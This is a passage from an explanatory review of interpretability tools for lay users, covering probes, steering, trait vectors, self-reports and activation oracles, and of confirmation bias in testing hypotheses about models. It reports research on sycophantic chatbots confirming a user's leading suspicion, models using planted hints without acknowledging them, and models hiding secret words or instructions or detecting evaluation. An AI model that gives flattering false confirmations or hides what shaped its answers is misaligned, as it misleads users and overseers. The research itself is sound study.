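One prompt can't support such a conclusion. "Steward" may be the first piece of "stewardess", which would fit the stereotype, or it may just be another job on an aircraft. To find out, the student would have to try many occupations, reverse the order of the pairs, and decide beforehand which words count as stereotyped. The students generally had little trouble posing questions and writing single prompts, but they struggled to design a series of tests. One generated more variants than they could read. Several asked, on their own, for a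 way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays, so the team added patching.

Lincroft and colleagues then ran a trial with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. They assigned 32 to PatchLens with a tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that teaches how the parts of a small language model fit together. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

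| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned difficulty operating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The PatchLens group answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly on average than the Transformer Explainer group (95% confidence interval for the difference −2.78 to 0.34). Since the interval includes zero, the trial doesn't establish that either tool taught more, although it makes a sizeable advantage for PatchLens unlikely. The trial could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. One question was unfair to the PatchLens group because its answers used the term "weights", which their tutorial never mentioned. Without it, the difference shrinks to −0.91.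 The Transformer Explainer group had also started with more interest in learning about AI.

The contrast in prompts is much larger, but part of it comes from the tools. PatchLens does nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Participants mostly put their own content into forms that the PatchLens tutorial had shown them. Twelve completed facts in the style of the landmark examples, and 14 built their own arithmetic patterns. Students in the workshop had also been able to write prompts, so the participants' prompts don't show that they could design a series of tests.

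The trial also did not check whether anyone drew a correct conclusion from a patch. One participant spent a long time on the dragging and doubted that it had ever worked. The PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly than the other group but rated its own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 against 3.30 out of 5. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to take users' confidence as a sign that they understood what they saw.

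### Predicting a chatbot's personality

Another way to make activations readable is to reduce them to a few scores with familiar names. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) does this for people who design their own chatbots. They write a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation, and the interface shows how empathetic, funny, formal or sycophantic the chatbot is likely to be.

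The scores come from *trait vectors*. To make one for empathy, the team had a language model write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for empathy and the other for detachment. They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each prompt on 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job, and collected 400 responses. A second language model rated the empathy of each response, and the team dropped responses that didn't fit their prompts. The trait vector is the average activations of the empathetic responses minus those of the detached ones. Like a CAV, it is a direction in the activations, but making it doesn't require training a classifier.

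To score a new system prompt, the software takes the activations at its last token and measures how far they extend along the trait vector:

score = (activations · trait vector) / length of the trait vector

With only two activations, a prompt at (2, 1) and a trait vector of (3, 4) would give a score of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The software then divides this score by the highest score from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible.

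This tests an encoding hypothesis about the system prompt. The validation measured how well the vectors register a request for a trait, not whether the chatbot will behave accordingly. For each trait, the team had a language model write 25 prompts that asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checked how well the scores followed the requested levels. R², the share of the variation in the scores explained by a straight-line relationship with those levels, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These figures are probably a little high, because the team used them to choose the layer.

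In the study, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, they rated how strongly they expected it to show each trait. Karny and colleagues treated the two ends of each trait separately, which let them compare expectations with scores for 15 traits, and they found a significant difference for 11. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and less serious, formal and sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

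Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they compared users' expectations only with the vector scores, not with what the chatbots wrote. A participant who expected an honest chatbot may have got one even if the vector score indicated otherwise. One of the larger discrepancies is for truthfulness, which was scored with the weakest vector, the one that runs from "truthful" to "hallucination". The two scales also have different units. An expectation of 8 out of 10 for empathy is a personal judgement, whereas a vector score of 0.8 means 80% of the score of the most extreme prompts.

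Prompt length may also have distorted the comparison. The team noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores even when the content was equivalent. Someone who described an empathetic chatbot at length could therefore receive a low score and appear to have overestimated its empathy. Expectations still correlated with scores for all 15 traits, so participants who expected a higher score tended to get one.

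Only 42 of the participants saw the scores. After chatting, they reported more trust in their chatbot than the other participants did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.042). However, the change in trust between before and after chatting did not differ significantly between the groups, and the team made nine other comparisons of questionnaire answers without correcting for multiple comparisons. People who saw the scores were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They revised their prompts about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots.

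Participants still liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. One participant had asked for honesty, saw a low score for it, and then received false information from the chatbot. In this one case, someone compared the score with the chatbot's behaviour, and the two matched. A study could make this comparison for every participant by having independent raters judge the conversations. Without that check, more trust is not necessarily an improvement.

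### Pinning a user's age or gender

A chatbot may adapt its answers to the person it is talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces TalkTuner, a tool that makes this visible. Beside an ordinary chat window, it displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, based on the model's activations. Users can also "pin" an attribute, such as by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

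The readings come from linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B. The team trained the probes on conversations that language models wrote while playing different users. Pinning an attribute is a form of *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it writes. The software adds a vector for the attribute to the activations at ten layers and keeps doing so until the answer is complete. In the same window, a user can therefore read an attribute to test whether the model encodes it and pin it to test whether the model uses it.

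The vectors that read an attribute best weren't the best for changing it. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each purpose, then tested both on 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it. For each question, they steered the model towards two opposite values, such as female and male, and asked GPT-4 to tell which answer was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 80% to 93% of the questions with the reading probes, depending on the attribute, and for 93% to 100% with the control probes, although the control probes were slightly less accurate at reading.

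Nineteen people tried the dashboard, most of them with a background in science or technology. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched the participants' own information 78% of the time. A reading that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model has inferred. One man had never mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The dashboard displayed "female", which was more useful for investigating the model than a correct reading would have been, because it explained the suggestions.

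Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. The team hadn't anticipated this bias. Three participants found that the answers became more detailed when they set gender to male.

In these tests, people who hadn't built the model checked their own hypotheses about it, but each test was a single trial without a control. If the chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the second itinerary might have been shorter anyway. Pinning the status to high would have been a good control. If that trip had also been eight days long, it would suggest that steering itself shortens answers. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently. If it doesn't, pinning the status to low may also change the level of education.

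Steering can push activations further than a normal conversation would. The Maldives test shows that the model responds to a strong signal of low status, but not that its estimate of this participant affected the first itinerary. To test that, he could have pinned the attribute to the opposite of its current reading and checked whether the answer changed.

### Sliders that change more than their labels name

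Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use steering to correct errors. The participants were not end users, and their model, CLIP, matches pictures with text rather than generating it, but the controls were similar. The software splits the model's activations into thousands of components, describes each one, and ranks them by their contribution to the answer. Users can then move a slider to multiply a component by any value from 0, which removes it, to 2.

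In one task, words written across a picture caused a wrong answer. In the other, the model predicted a lower-status job for a woman than for a man. All eight participants corrected both errors, seven of them by suppressing components they suspected. If suppressing a component restores the right answer, that component contributed to the error, at least for that picture.

Two participants also boosted components they wanted the model to use. One first suppressed the components for text and then strengthened those for bananas, which brought the wrong answer "zebra" down from 72% to 11%. The second step is much weaker evidence than the first, because strengthening the banana components would make "banana" a more likely answer whatever had caused the mistake.

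Another participant corrected the first error after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. Users can therefore correct an error without understanding its cause. The tasks were also easy, since the misleading text and the person's gender were visible in the pictures.

Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider worked. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, and one thought it retrained the model. An end user with that belief might conclude that the correction applies to all future pictures. Still, five mentioned limits to their causal claims without being asked, such as the possibility that changing one component might affect others.

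In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) studied 16 people revising short texts. For each writing task, DimSteer has a language model produce 30 drafts and finds up to three directions along which the model's activations differ most between drafts. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the difference. The user can then steer the next draft by moving a slider with that name, such as "Formality" or "Vividness".

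Participants mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described. The median was 4.5, which was not significantly above the neutral midpoint of 4 (p = 0.074). Thirteen of the 16 used a view that marked every difference between the old and new drafts, and nine kept it open throughout.

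A slider's side effects matter more to a user who is testing a hypothesis than to a writer who just wants a better draft. Suppose a user wants to know whether a chatbot makes more factual mistakes when it is warmer. If the "Warmth" slider also makes the answers longer, the extra mistakes may come from the length. To find out, the user would have to compare answers of similar length.

Mallavarapu and Gu treat each direction as an "interface hypothesis" that users should inspect and may reject. A language model generates the direction's name from only a few drafts, so the name may be wrong. The sliders help people think of things to test. All 16 participants found the suggested changes relevant, and 15 doubted they would have thought of them on their own when writing a prompt.

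### Asking a model about itself

The simplest interface is the chat window, where a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and will usually get a fluent explanation. The model generates this explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without using any information about how the model produced the answer. It could still be accurate in principle, because each new token can draw on the activations of earlier ones.

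Several findings suggest that models often give explanations of that kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In another experiment from the survey, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did, so it seemed to have no special access to those probabilities.

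To find out whether a model's report about itself reflects an internal state, researchers need to know that state in advance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses *concept injection*, in which experimenters add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. After they injected a vector for text in capital letters, a model described something overly intense and high-volume. The reports were sometimes accurate, but not reliably. According to the paper, a model can also give a correct report without introspecting. For example, it may correctly call itself a transformer because its training data contained that statement.

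A model may answer "yes, I notice something" for more than one reason. *Latent Introspection* (2026) distinguishes a report of a specific concept from a vague signal that something is off, which would only make "yes" more likely, and from a tendency to use words related to the injected concept. To reduce that tendency, the experimenters inject the concept during the first part of a conversation and remove it before asking whether the model notices anything. The text of the conversation is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't infer the answer from what it has written.

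*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, the state must cause it, and that influence must stay inside the model, which rules out inferring the answer from earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just translate the state into words. An end user can't check any of these conditions in a chat window. The survey concludes that the evidence for special access is mixed, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites both successful injection experiments and work that found self-reports unreliable.

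### Asking a second model about the activations

A user could question a decoder, a second language model that receives the first one's activations, instead of relying on the first model's own account. Researchers call this task *LatentQA*. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer a wide range of such questions.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the software takes an activation vector from the model under study, scales it to the length of the oracle's own activation there, and adds the two. The oracles' training data contained about a million questions with known answers. Some were about a model's instructions, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were about which words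 came before or after the ones that produced the activations.

For a difficult test, the team used 20 models that other researchers had each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. With models that followed a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. This is clear progress, but the oracle still got the secret word wrong about four times in five, and a user who asks about one unknown model can't tell whether the answer is right. The wording of the question also mattered, so the team wrote two versions for each task, tried both on separate examples, and reported the better one.

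Even a correct answer may not reveal what the model encoded. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text. Suppose a user writes "my husband and I" and the oracle answers that the chatbot represents her as a woman. The oracle may have recovered the phrase and inferred her gender itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word doesn't appear in the text.

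A negative answer from an activation oracle is no more reliable than a positive one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations represent from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle may answer that a concept is absent when the activations do represent it. And because an oracle only reads the activations, testing whether the model uses a concept still requires patching or steering.

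### When the question contains the answer

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about mortgages, mentions her job, and gets a very simple answer. She asks, "Did you simplify this because I'm a nurse?" The chatbot apologises and says it did. She may take this as a confession, even though her own question suggested both that the answer was simplified and why.

The model computes its reply from the whole conversation, which now includes the user's suspicion. The reply need not use any information about how the model produced its first answer. If the model tends to agree with users, her suspicion alone is enough to produce a "yes" that sounds like an admission but only repeats her hypothesis. If she had asked, "You didn't simplify this because of my job, did you?", the same tendency could have produced a denial.

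Chen and colleagues describe *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they probably want to hear. The experiments with planted hints show that material in a prompt can change a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. These findings, together with the doubts about self-reports, make it likely that a leading question can produce a false confirmation. The evidence is indirect, however, and gives no estimate of how often this happens when people ask about their own suspicions.

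Questions to a decoder can be leading too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed that it was "in evaluation or in deployment", meaning in a test or in real use. The researchers also asked with the options reversed, in case the oracle favoured the one it read last, and averaged the results. Suppose the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment" is 1.0 when "evaluation" comes last and −0.6 when it comes first. The average is 0.2, so most of the 1.0 comes from the order. Averaging doesn't remove assumptions built into the question, such as that the model has a belief about the matter at all.

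The nurse can run a similar check by going back to the point just after the first answer and starting several copies of the conversation from there. In one copy she could ask whether her job made the answer simpler, in another whether her job made it more technical, and in a third whether the town she mentioned made it simpler. If the chatbot says yes every time, its "yes" to the first question is no evidence that her job made the answer simpler.

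If the model answers yes only to the first question, that is still weak evidence. It has learned from human writing that people sometimes talk down to others because of their jobs, so its answer could be the same plausible guess an outsider would make. Comparing its responses is a better test than asking for explanations. She can send the same mortgage question in new conversations, half with "I'm a nurse" and half with "I'm a lawyer", and have someone who doesn't know which is which rate how simple the answers are.

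## How users come to confirm what they already believe

The nurse stated her suspicion in her question, so the chatbot could confirm it just by agreeing. A pneumonia classifier can't do that, but a radiologist testing one can still reach the answer she expects, because she chooses the tests and interprets the results. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence, or interpret it, in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Klayman and Ha (1987) warn in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that researchers have used the term for several habits that need not occur together.

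Users can favor their own hypothesis when they choose the question, choose the test, read the result and decide when to stop. The radiologist asks whether the classifier reads the marker. If she had asked what the puzzling X-rays have in common, she might have noticed the grain in images from the portable machine. She then tests only X-rays on which she expects the marker to matter. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.88, she takes this as support. If it stays the same, she decides that the grain must have kept it up. That may be true, but she doesn't look for a second cause when the score falls. She stops once a few results support her hypothesis, but would have kept testing if they hadn't.

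### Three numbers and a rule

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To find the rule, the students made up more sets of three numbers and wrote down their reason for each. Wason told them whether each set conformed before they tried another. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

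The rule was that the numbers increase. Most participants thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also fits the real rule, so a participant could have kept trying them without ever discovering the mistake. A set that broke the participant's own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, would have exposed the mistake, because Wason would have said that it fit the real rule.

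Six participants got the rule right the first time they announced one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Before their first announcement, the six had tried 8.0 sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. For every set that fitted the reasons they had written down, the six had tried 1.79 that didn't, while the 22 had tried 0.24. Fifteen of the 22 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with their own ideas.

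Participants tended to keep their first ideas. For 18 of the 22, the reason for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced. After Wason told participants that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in just over half of the cases. Three participants announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing they had changed it.

A "no" from Wason didn't always help either. Someone who believed in "numbers that go up by two" might try 6, 4, 2 and learn that it didn't fit Wason's rule, but their own rule excluded it too. These participants could learn that their rule was wrong only from a "yes" to a set that it excluded.

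The task was somewhat misleading, because Wason's rule was so broad that it covered all the obvious guesses. He also acknowledged that the students might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in a number puzzle. Of the 13 students who announced one wrong rule, ten got it right on the next attempt. This suggests that many could correct themselves once they knew they were wrong, but the radiologist has no experimenter to tell her when she is wrong.

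A user may believe that a classifier responds to markers on X-rays when it actually responds to any bright object near the edge. X-rays with markers will keep confirming her narrower hypothesis. She can discover the mistake only by testing X-rays for which she expects no effect, such as those with a heart monitor wire and no marker.

### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Wason's participants mostly used *positive tests*, trying sets that they expected to conform to the rule. Klayman and Ha argue that this habit is generally reasonable and is different from avoiding evidence against one's hypothesis. A positive test can fail, but how the hypothesis differs from the truth determines whether one ever will. In the radiologist's case, the possibilities include the following.

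| What really raises the score | The hypothesis "markers raise the score" is | Could X-rays with a marker expose the error? | Could X-rays without a marker expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bright object near the edge | too narrow | No | Yes |
| Only the markers used with the portable machine | too broad | Yes | No |
| The portable machine's grain, with or without a marker | partly overlapping | Yes | Yes |

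Wason's task corresponds to the top row. In the middle row, someone who had learned from Wason to test only cases outside the hypothesis would never find the error. The radiologist doesn't know which row describes her case, but Klayman and Ha show that she can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to prove her wrong.

Suppose she has 1,000 X-rays of clear lungs. The classifier gives 100 of them a puzzlingly high score, and 100 show a marker, but only 60 have both. The 40 X-rays with a marker and an ordinary score, and the 40 with a high score and no marker, all count against the idea that the marker explains the high scores. If she runs the positive test and picks an X-ray with a marker at random, her chance of finding one of these exceptions is 40 in 100. If she picks one without a marker, the chance is 40 in 900, or about 4%, so the positive test is nine times as likely to find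 an exception.

This works because high scores are rare and her hypothesis covers about as many X-rays as there are high scores. When those two numbers are equal, there are as many X-rays with a marker and a low score as there are with a high score and no marker. Exceptions are therefore easier to find among the X-rays with a marker if that group is the smaller one, and among those without a marker if high scores are common. In a pool of mostly emergency X-rays, for example, 700 of 1,000 might get high scores and 700 might show a marker, with 600 doing both. That would leave 100 exceptions among the 700 X-rays with a marker (14%) and 100 among the 300 without (33%).

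She can find high scores without a marker more quickly by checking the 100 high-scoring X-rays in the first example instead of the 900 unmarked ones, since 40% of them lack one. Klayman and Ha regard this as part of the same strategy because it also starts from cases where the effect is present.

Some tests give the user no evidence, whichever group they come from. Klayman and Ha review experiments in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this similarly, because they have to say what they would do even if they wouldn't want to do it. In later experiments, people did choose questions that the two would answer differently when such questions were available. They still preferred questions to which "yes" would support their hypothesis, such as asking a supposed introvert whether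 she is shy. That preference does little harm, because an extrovert would probably say no.

At other times the informative cases are missing. Klayman and Ha mention university admissions panels, which can see how well the students they admitted are doing but not how the rejected ones would have done. The radiologist could have a similar problem if her software sends her only the X-rays that the classifier has flagged. She would have to ask to see X-rays with a marker and an ordinary score, which are half of the exceptions in the first example.

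### How far a result should change her mind

Suppose the radiologist is 60% sure that the classifier uses the marker, and the only alternative she considers is that it uses signs of disease in the lungs. She tests an X-ray with a marker, and the classifier calls it positive, as she predicted. If the classifier uses the marker, it calls 90% of such X-rays positive. If it uses the disease, it still calls 85% of them positive, because most of the marked X-rays she picks come from emergency patients with pneumonia. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives her new degree of belief:

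0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.54 / 0.88 = 0.61

Her prediction came true, but her belief should rise by only about one percentage point because the result was almost as likely under the other hypothesis.

Now suppose she erases the marker and the call flips from positive to negative. If the classifier uses the marker, this happens with a probability of 0.8, and if it uses the disease, with a probability of 0.1. The same formula gives

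0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92

If the call doesn't flip, her belief should fall to 0.25. This test is worth running because it can go badly for her.

Klayman and Ha measure the value of a test by the average size of the change in belief expected beforehand. For the marked X-ray, her belief has an 88% chance of rising by about 0.014 and a 12% chance of falling by 0.1, to 0.5, so the average change is 0.024. For the erasure it is 0.336, 14 times as much. In both tests, the favourable and unfavourable results contribute equally to the average, so a test that is expected to lower her belief very little is also expected to raise it very little.

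To reach 0.92 with marked X-rays alone, she would need 37 positive calls in a row, and a single negative call would cancel about seven of them. If she took the marked X-rays from a list of those the classifier had already flagged as positive, even a thousand wouldn't help, because every call would be positive whichever hypothesis was true.

Reading results generously also makes a success weaker evidence. If she counts any fall in the score as a success, instead of only a flipped call, successes become more likely under both hypotheses. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.6, a success should raise her belief only to 0.70, and she would be overconfident if she still raised it to 0.92.

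Stopping as soon as a result supports her hypothesis can mislead her more. Suppose she erases the marker from five X-rays, and the classifier still calls the first four positive but changes its call on the fifth. If she dismisses the first four as bad examples and counts only the fifth, she will put her belief that the classifier uses the marker at 0.92. If the results are independent, all five together should lower it to 0.03, because four failures in a row would be very unlikely if the classifier used the marker. Repeated testing also makes chance findings more common.

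The answer of 0.92 also depends on which hypotheses the radiologist listed. A classifier that responds to any bright object near the edge would also change its prediction when the marker disappears. Because she left that possibility out, its share of the probability went to the marker hypothesis, and the formula can't correct for the omission.

### Explanations that look convincing

Software often displays an explanation next to a prediction, and people with a belief of their own have to interpret that explanation too. Experiments on this usually measure whether people believe a prediction is *right*, not what they believe the model has *learned*. The radiologist may agree that a patient has pneumonia and still think the classifier relied on the marker. Or she may be sure the classifier is wrong about a patient without knowing why.

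*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied the first kind of belief with 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a picture, a model's prediction and an explanation of it, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Two of the explanation methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produced heat maps showing which parts of the picture mattered to the prediction. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, matched parts of the picture with patches from training pictures.

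| Explanation and pictures | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the participants had little prior belief to confirm, because most were not bird experts and the software didn't show them the names of the predicted classes. The studies also had no group without explanations, because without class names that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Some of the effect may come from a general tendency to say yes, or from the reasonable expectation that a classifier is usually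 right.

The small differences between the two columns are more informative. When BagNet classified everyday objects, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, so the explanations hardly helped them tell the two apart. In a harder task, participants saw four predictions with their explanations side by side and had to choose the correct one. When the classifier's first choice was wrong, they chose correctly 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

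Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) suggest in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that people may judge an explanation by whether it highlights what they would have highlighted themselves, a danger they call "explanation confirmation bias". Their 136 participants worked with an AI system that answered questions about short texts and was right half the time. Those who trusted the system more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, generally did worse. Participants did best with the type of explanation that was rated lowest for helpfulness and quality, although performance didn't differ significantly between types. The correlation between satisfaction and worse performance doesn't show that liking an explanation causes mistakes, because it makes sense to distrust a system that is wrong half the time.

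A user may also have several explanations to choose from. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, even when each correctly measures what it was designed to measure. If one heat map highlights the marker and another highlights the lungs, the radiologist could keep the first and dismiss the second as a software fault. To avoid this, she would have to choose a method before seeing either map.

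### Counsellors who disagreed with the model

Participants' answers in the Mechanical Turk experiments had few consequences. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied counsellors doing their ordinary jobs at a public employment service in the European Union. They had to assess whether newly registered people were likely to be out of work for a year or more. A model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. The 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that had contributed most to the rating, while the 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the score and the rating.

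The researchers inferred what counsellors believed from how counsellors who saw no explanations changed the model's ratings. College education stood out because the model tended to associate it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors tended to lower the rating of people who had it.

Wan and colleagues then compared the final assessments with what happened to the people in 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When the explanation didn't include college education, counsellors who saw explanations were correct 3.5 percentage points less often than those who didn't see them. This gap grew by a further 10.4 points when the explanation did include college education, mostly because of cases in which the counsellors overruled the model. They were also less confident in those decisions, so they don't seem to have been blindly sure.

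Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to the one feature on which they and the model disagreed, and away from everything else about the person. This fits the result, but the study didn't measure attention. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of counsellors, because the researchers randomised whole job centres and there were only six. If the three centres with explanations handled graduates differently from the others, that could have produced the same pattern. The result also doesn't mean that people should always defer to the model. As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, a counsellor's belief may reflect information the model lacks, in which case disagreeing would improve the decision.

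The radiologist is in a similar position when an explanation lists "marker" among the reasons for a high score. She knows that a marker has no bearing on pneumonia and may overrule the classifier for that reason alone. She could be right that the classifier has learned to use the marker and still miss a patient who is ill.

### Beliefs about what a model does

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, come closer to the radiologist's question because they asked people to predict a model's answers. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people often reject the argument that if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The argument is valid, but everyone knows that birds fly. González and colleagues suspected that people similarly assume a model will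 give the answer they consider true.

They tested this with a model that, given a question and a short text, answered with the first occurrence in the text of the question's last word. For comparison, they used a model trained to answer questions properly. Each of 123 people predicted the answers of one of the two models. After each prediction, the software locked their response and showed them the model's actual answer. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw the ten words that mattered most to the model's answer according to plain gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to each word. A third saw the top ten words according to integrated gradients, a refinement of the same idea.

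| What participants saw | Predicted the strange model's answer | Gave the true answer instead | Predicted the ordinary model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16% | 48% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 84% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 6% | 79% |

These figures leave out each person's first 15 questions, which served as practice. Without explanations, participants still gave the true answer three times as often as the strange model's answer. They had repeatedly seen the model go wrong in the same way but hadn't worked out its simple rule.

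Here explanations *reduced* people's reliance on their own beliefs, whereas in *HIVE* they hardly helped people see that a prediction was wrong. The tasks differ, though. An explanation may show which words a model used without showing whether it should have used them. The strange model's rule was also very simple, and the highlighted words could reveal the model's answer, so participants may have copied a highlighted word without understanding the rule.

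Participants again relied on their own beliefs when the ordinary model made unusual mistakes. González and colleagues added sentences to the texts that mislead models but not people. With plain gradients, participants gave the true answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time (the two sometimes coincided). This matters because most suspicions about real products concern a model that is usually right. A user can predict such a model quite well by giving the right answer and never notice that it has learned a spurious cue.

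The best explanation method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the ordinary model but worse with the strange one. A company that tested explanation methods only on an ordinary model could therefore pick the one that works worse when something has gone wrong with the model.

Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two studies of this. Laypeople played an abstract investment game, and property experts estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Participants decided alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of how each feature had contributed. According to an earlier version of the paper, explanations led people to weigh the available information more like the model did. But their beliefs about which information was relevant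 changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary of the project by the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, warns that people may apply what they have learned from such explanations in other areas. A radiologist who reads in an explanation that a patient's posture contributed to a pneumonia prediction might come to believe in a link that exists only in the training data. She is unlikely to make this mistake with a feature like "marker", because the idea that markers cause pneumonia is absurd.

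People can misjudge a model after trying it once, even without being given an explanation of it. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed ten people with no AI expertise improving a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The tool they used supported systematic comparisons, but the participants mostly tried whatever came to mind. When a change worked or failed in one conversation, they tended to assume it would do so in general. They also expected the chatbot to follow instructions as a person would. The study was small and observational, and it doesn't show how often such conclusions were wrong. Its findings are consistent with the behaviour of Wason's participants, who announced their first wrong rule after fewer than four attempts on average.

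### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some evidence supports most of the proposed remedies, but it usually concerns number puzzles, school science or decisions about individual cases. Of the studies described here, only the one by González and colleagues checked people's beliefs about a model against a known answer.

In their study, the software locked every prediction before showing the model's answer, so participants couldn't pretend afterwards that they had expected it. Their predictions of the strange model improved after about 15 examples when they were given explanations, but without explanations they were no better after practice than at the start. Committing to a prediction and seeing the outcome was therefore not enough to correct a false belief about the model, at least over 35 questions. The advice to write down a prediction first may still have other benefits. If the radiologist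 has to write "the call will flip" in advance, she can't later count a fall from 0.91 to 0.88 as confirmation. But the study had no group that skipped the predictions, so it can't show whether making them helped at all.

Asking for a rival hypothesis has better support from psychology. In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, researchers gave people Wason's task but labeled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it conformed to the rule. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else, so the problem was logically the same. Participants were much more successful, although they made even fewer attempts than usual to test cases outside their hypothesis. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of both, so a positive test of one rule also tested the limits of the other.

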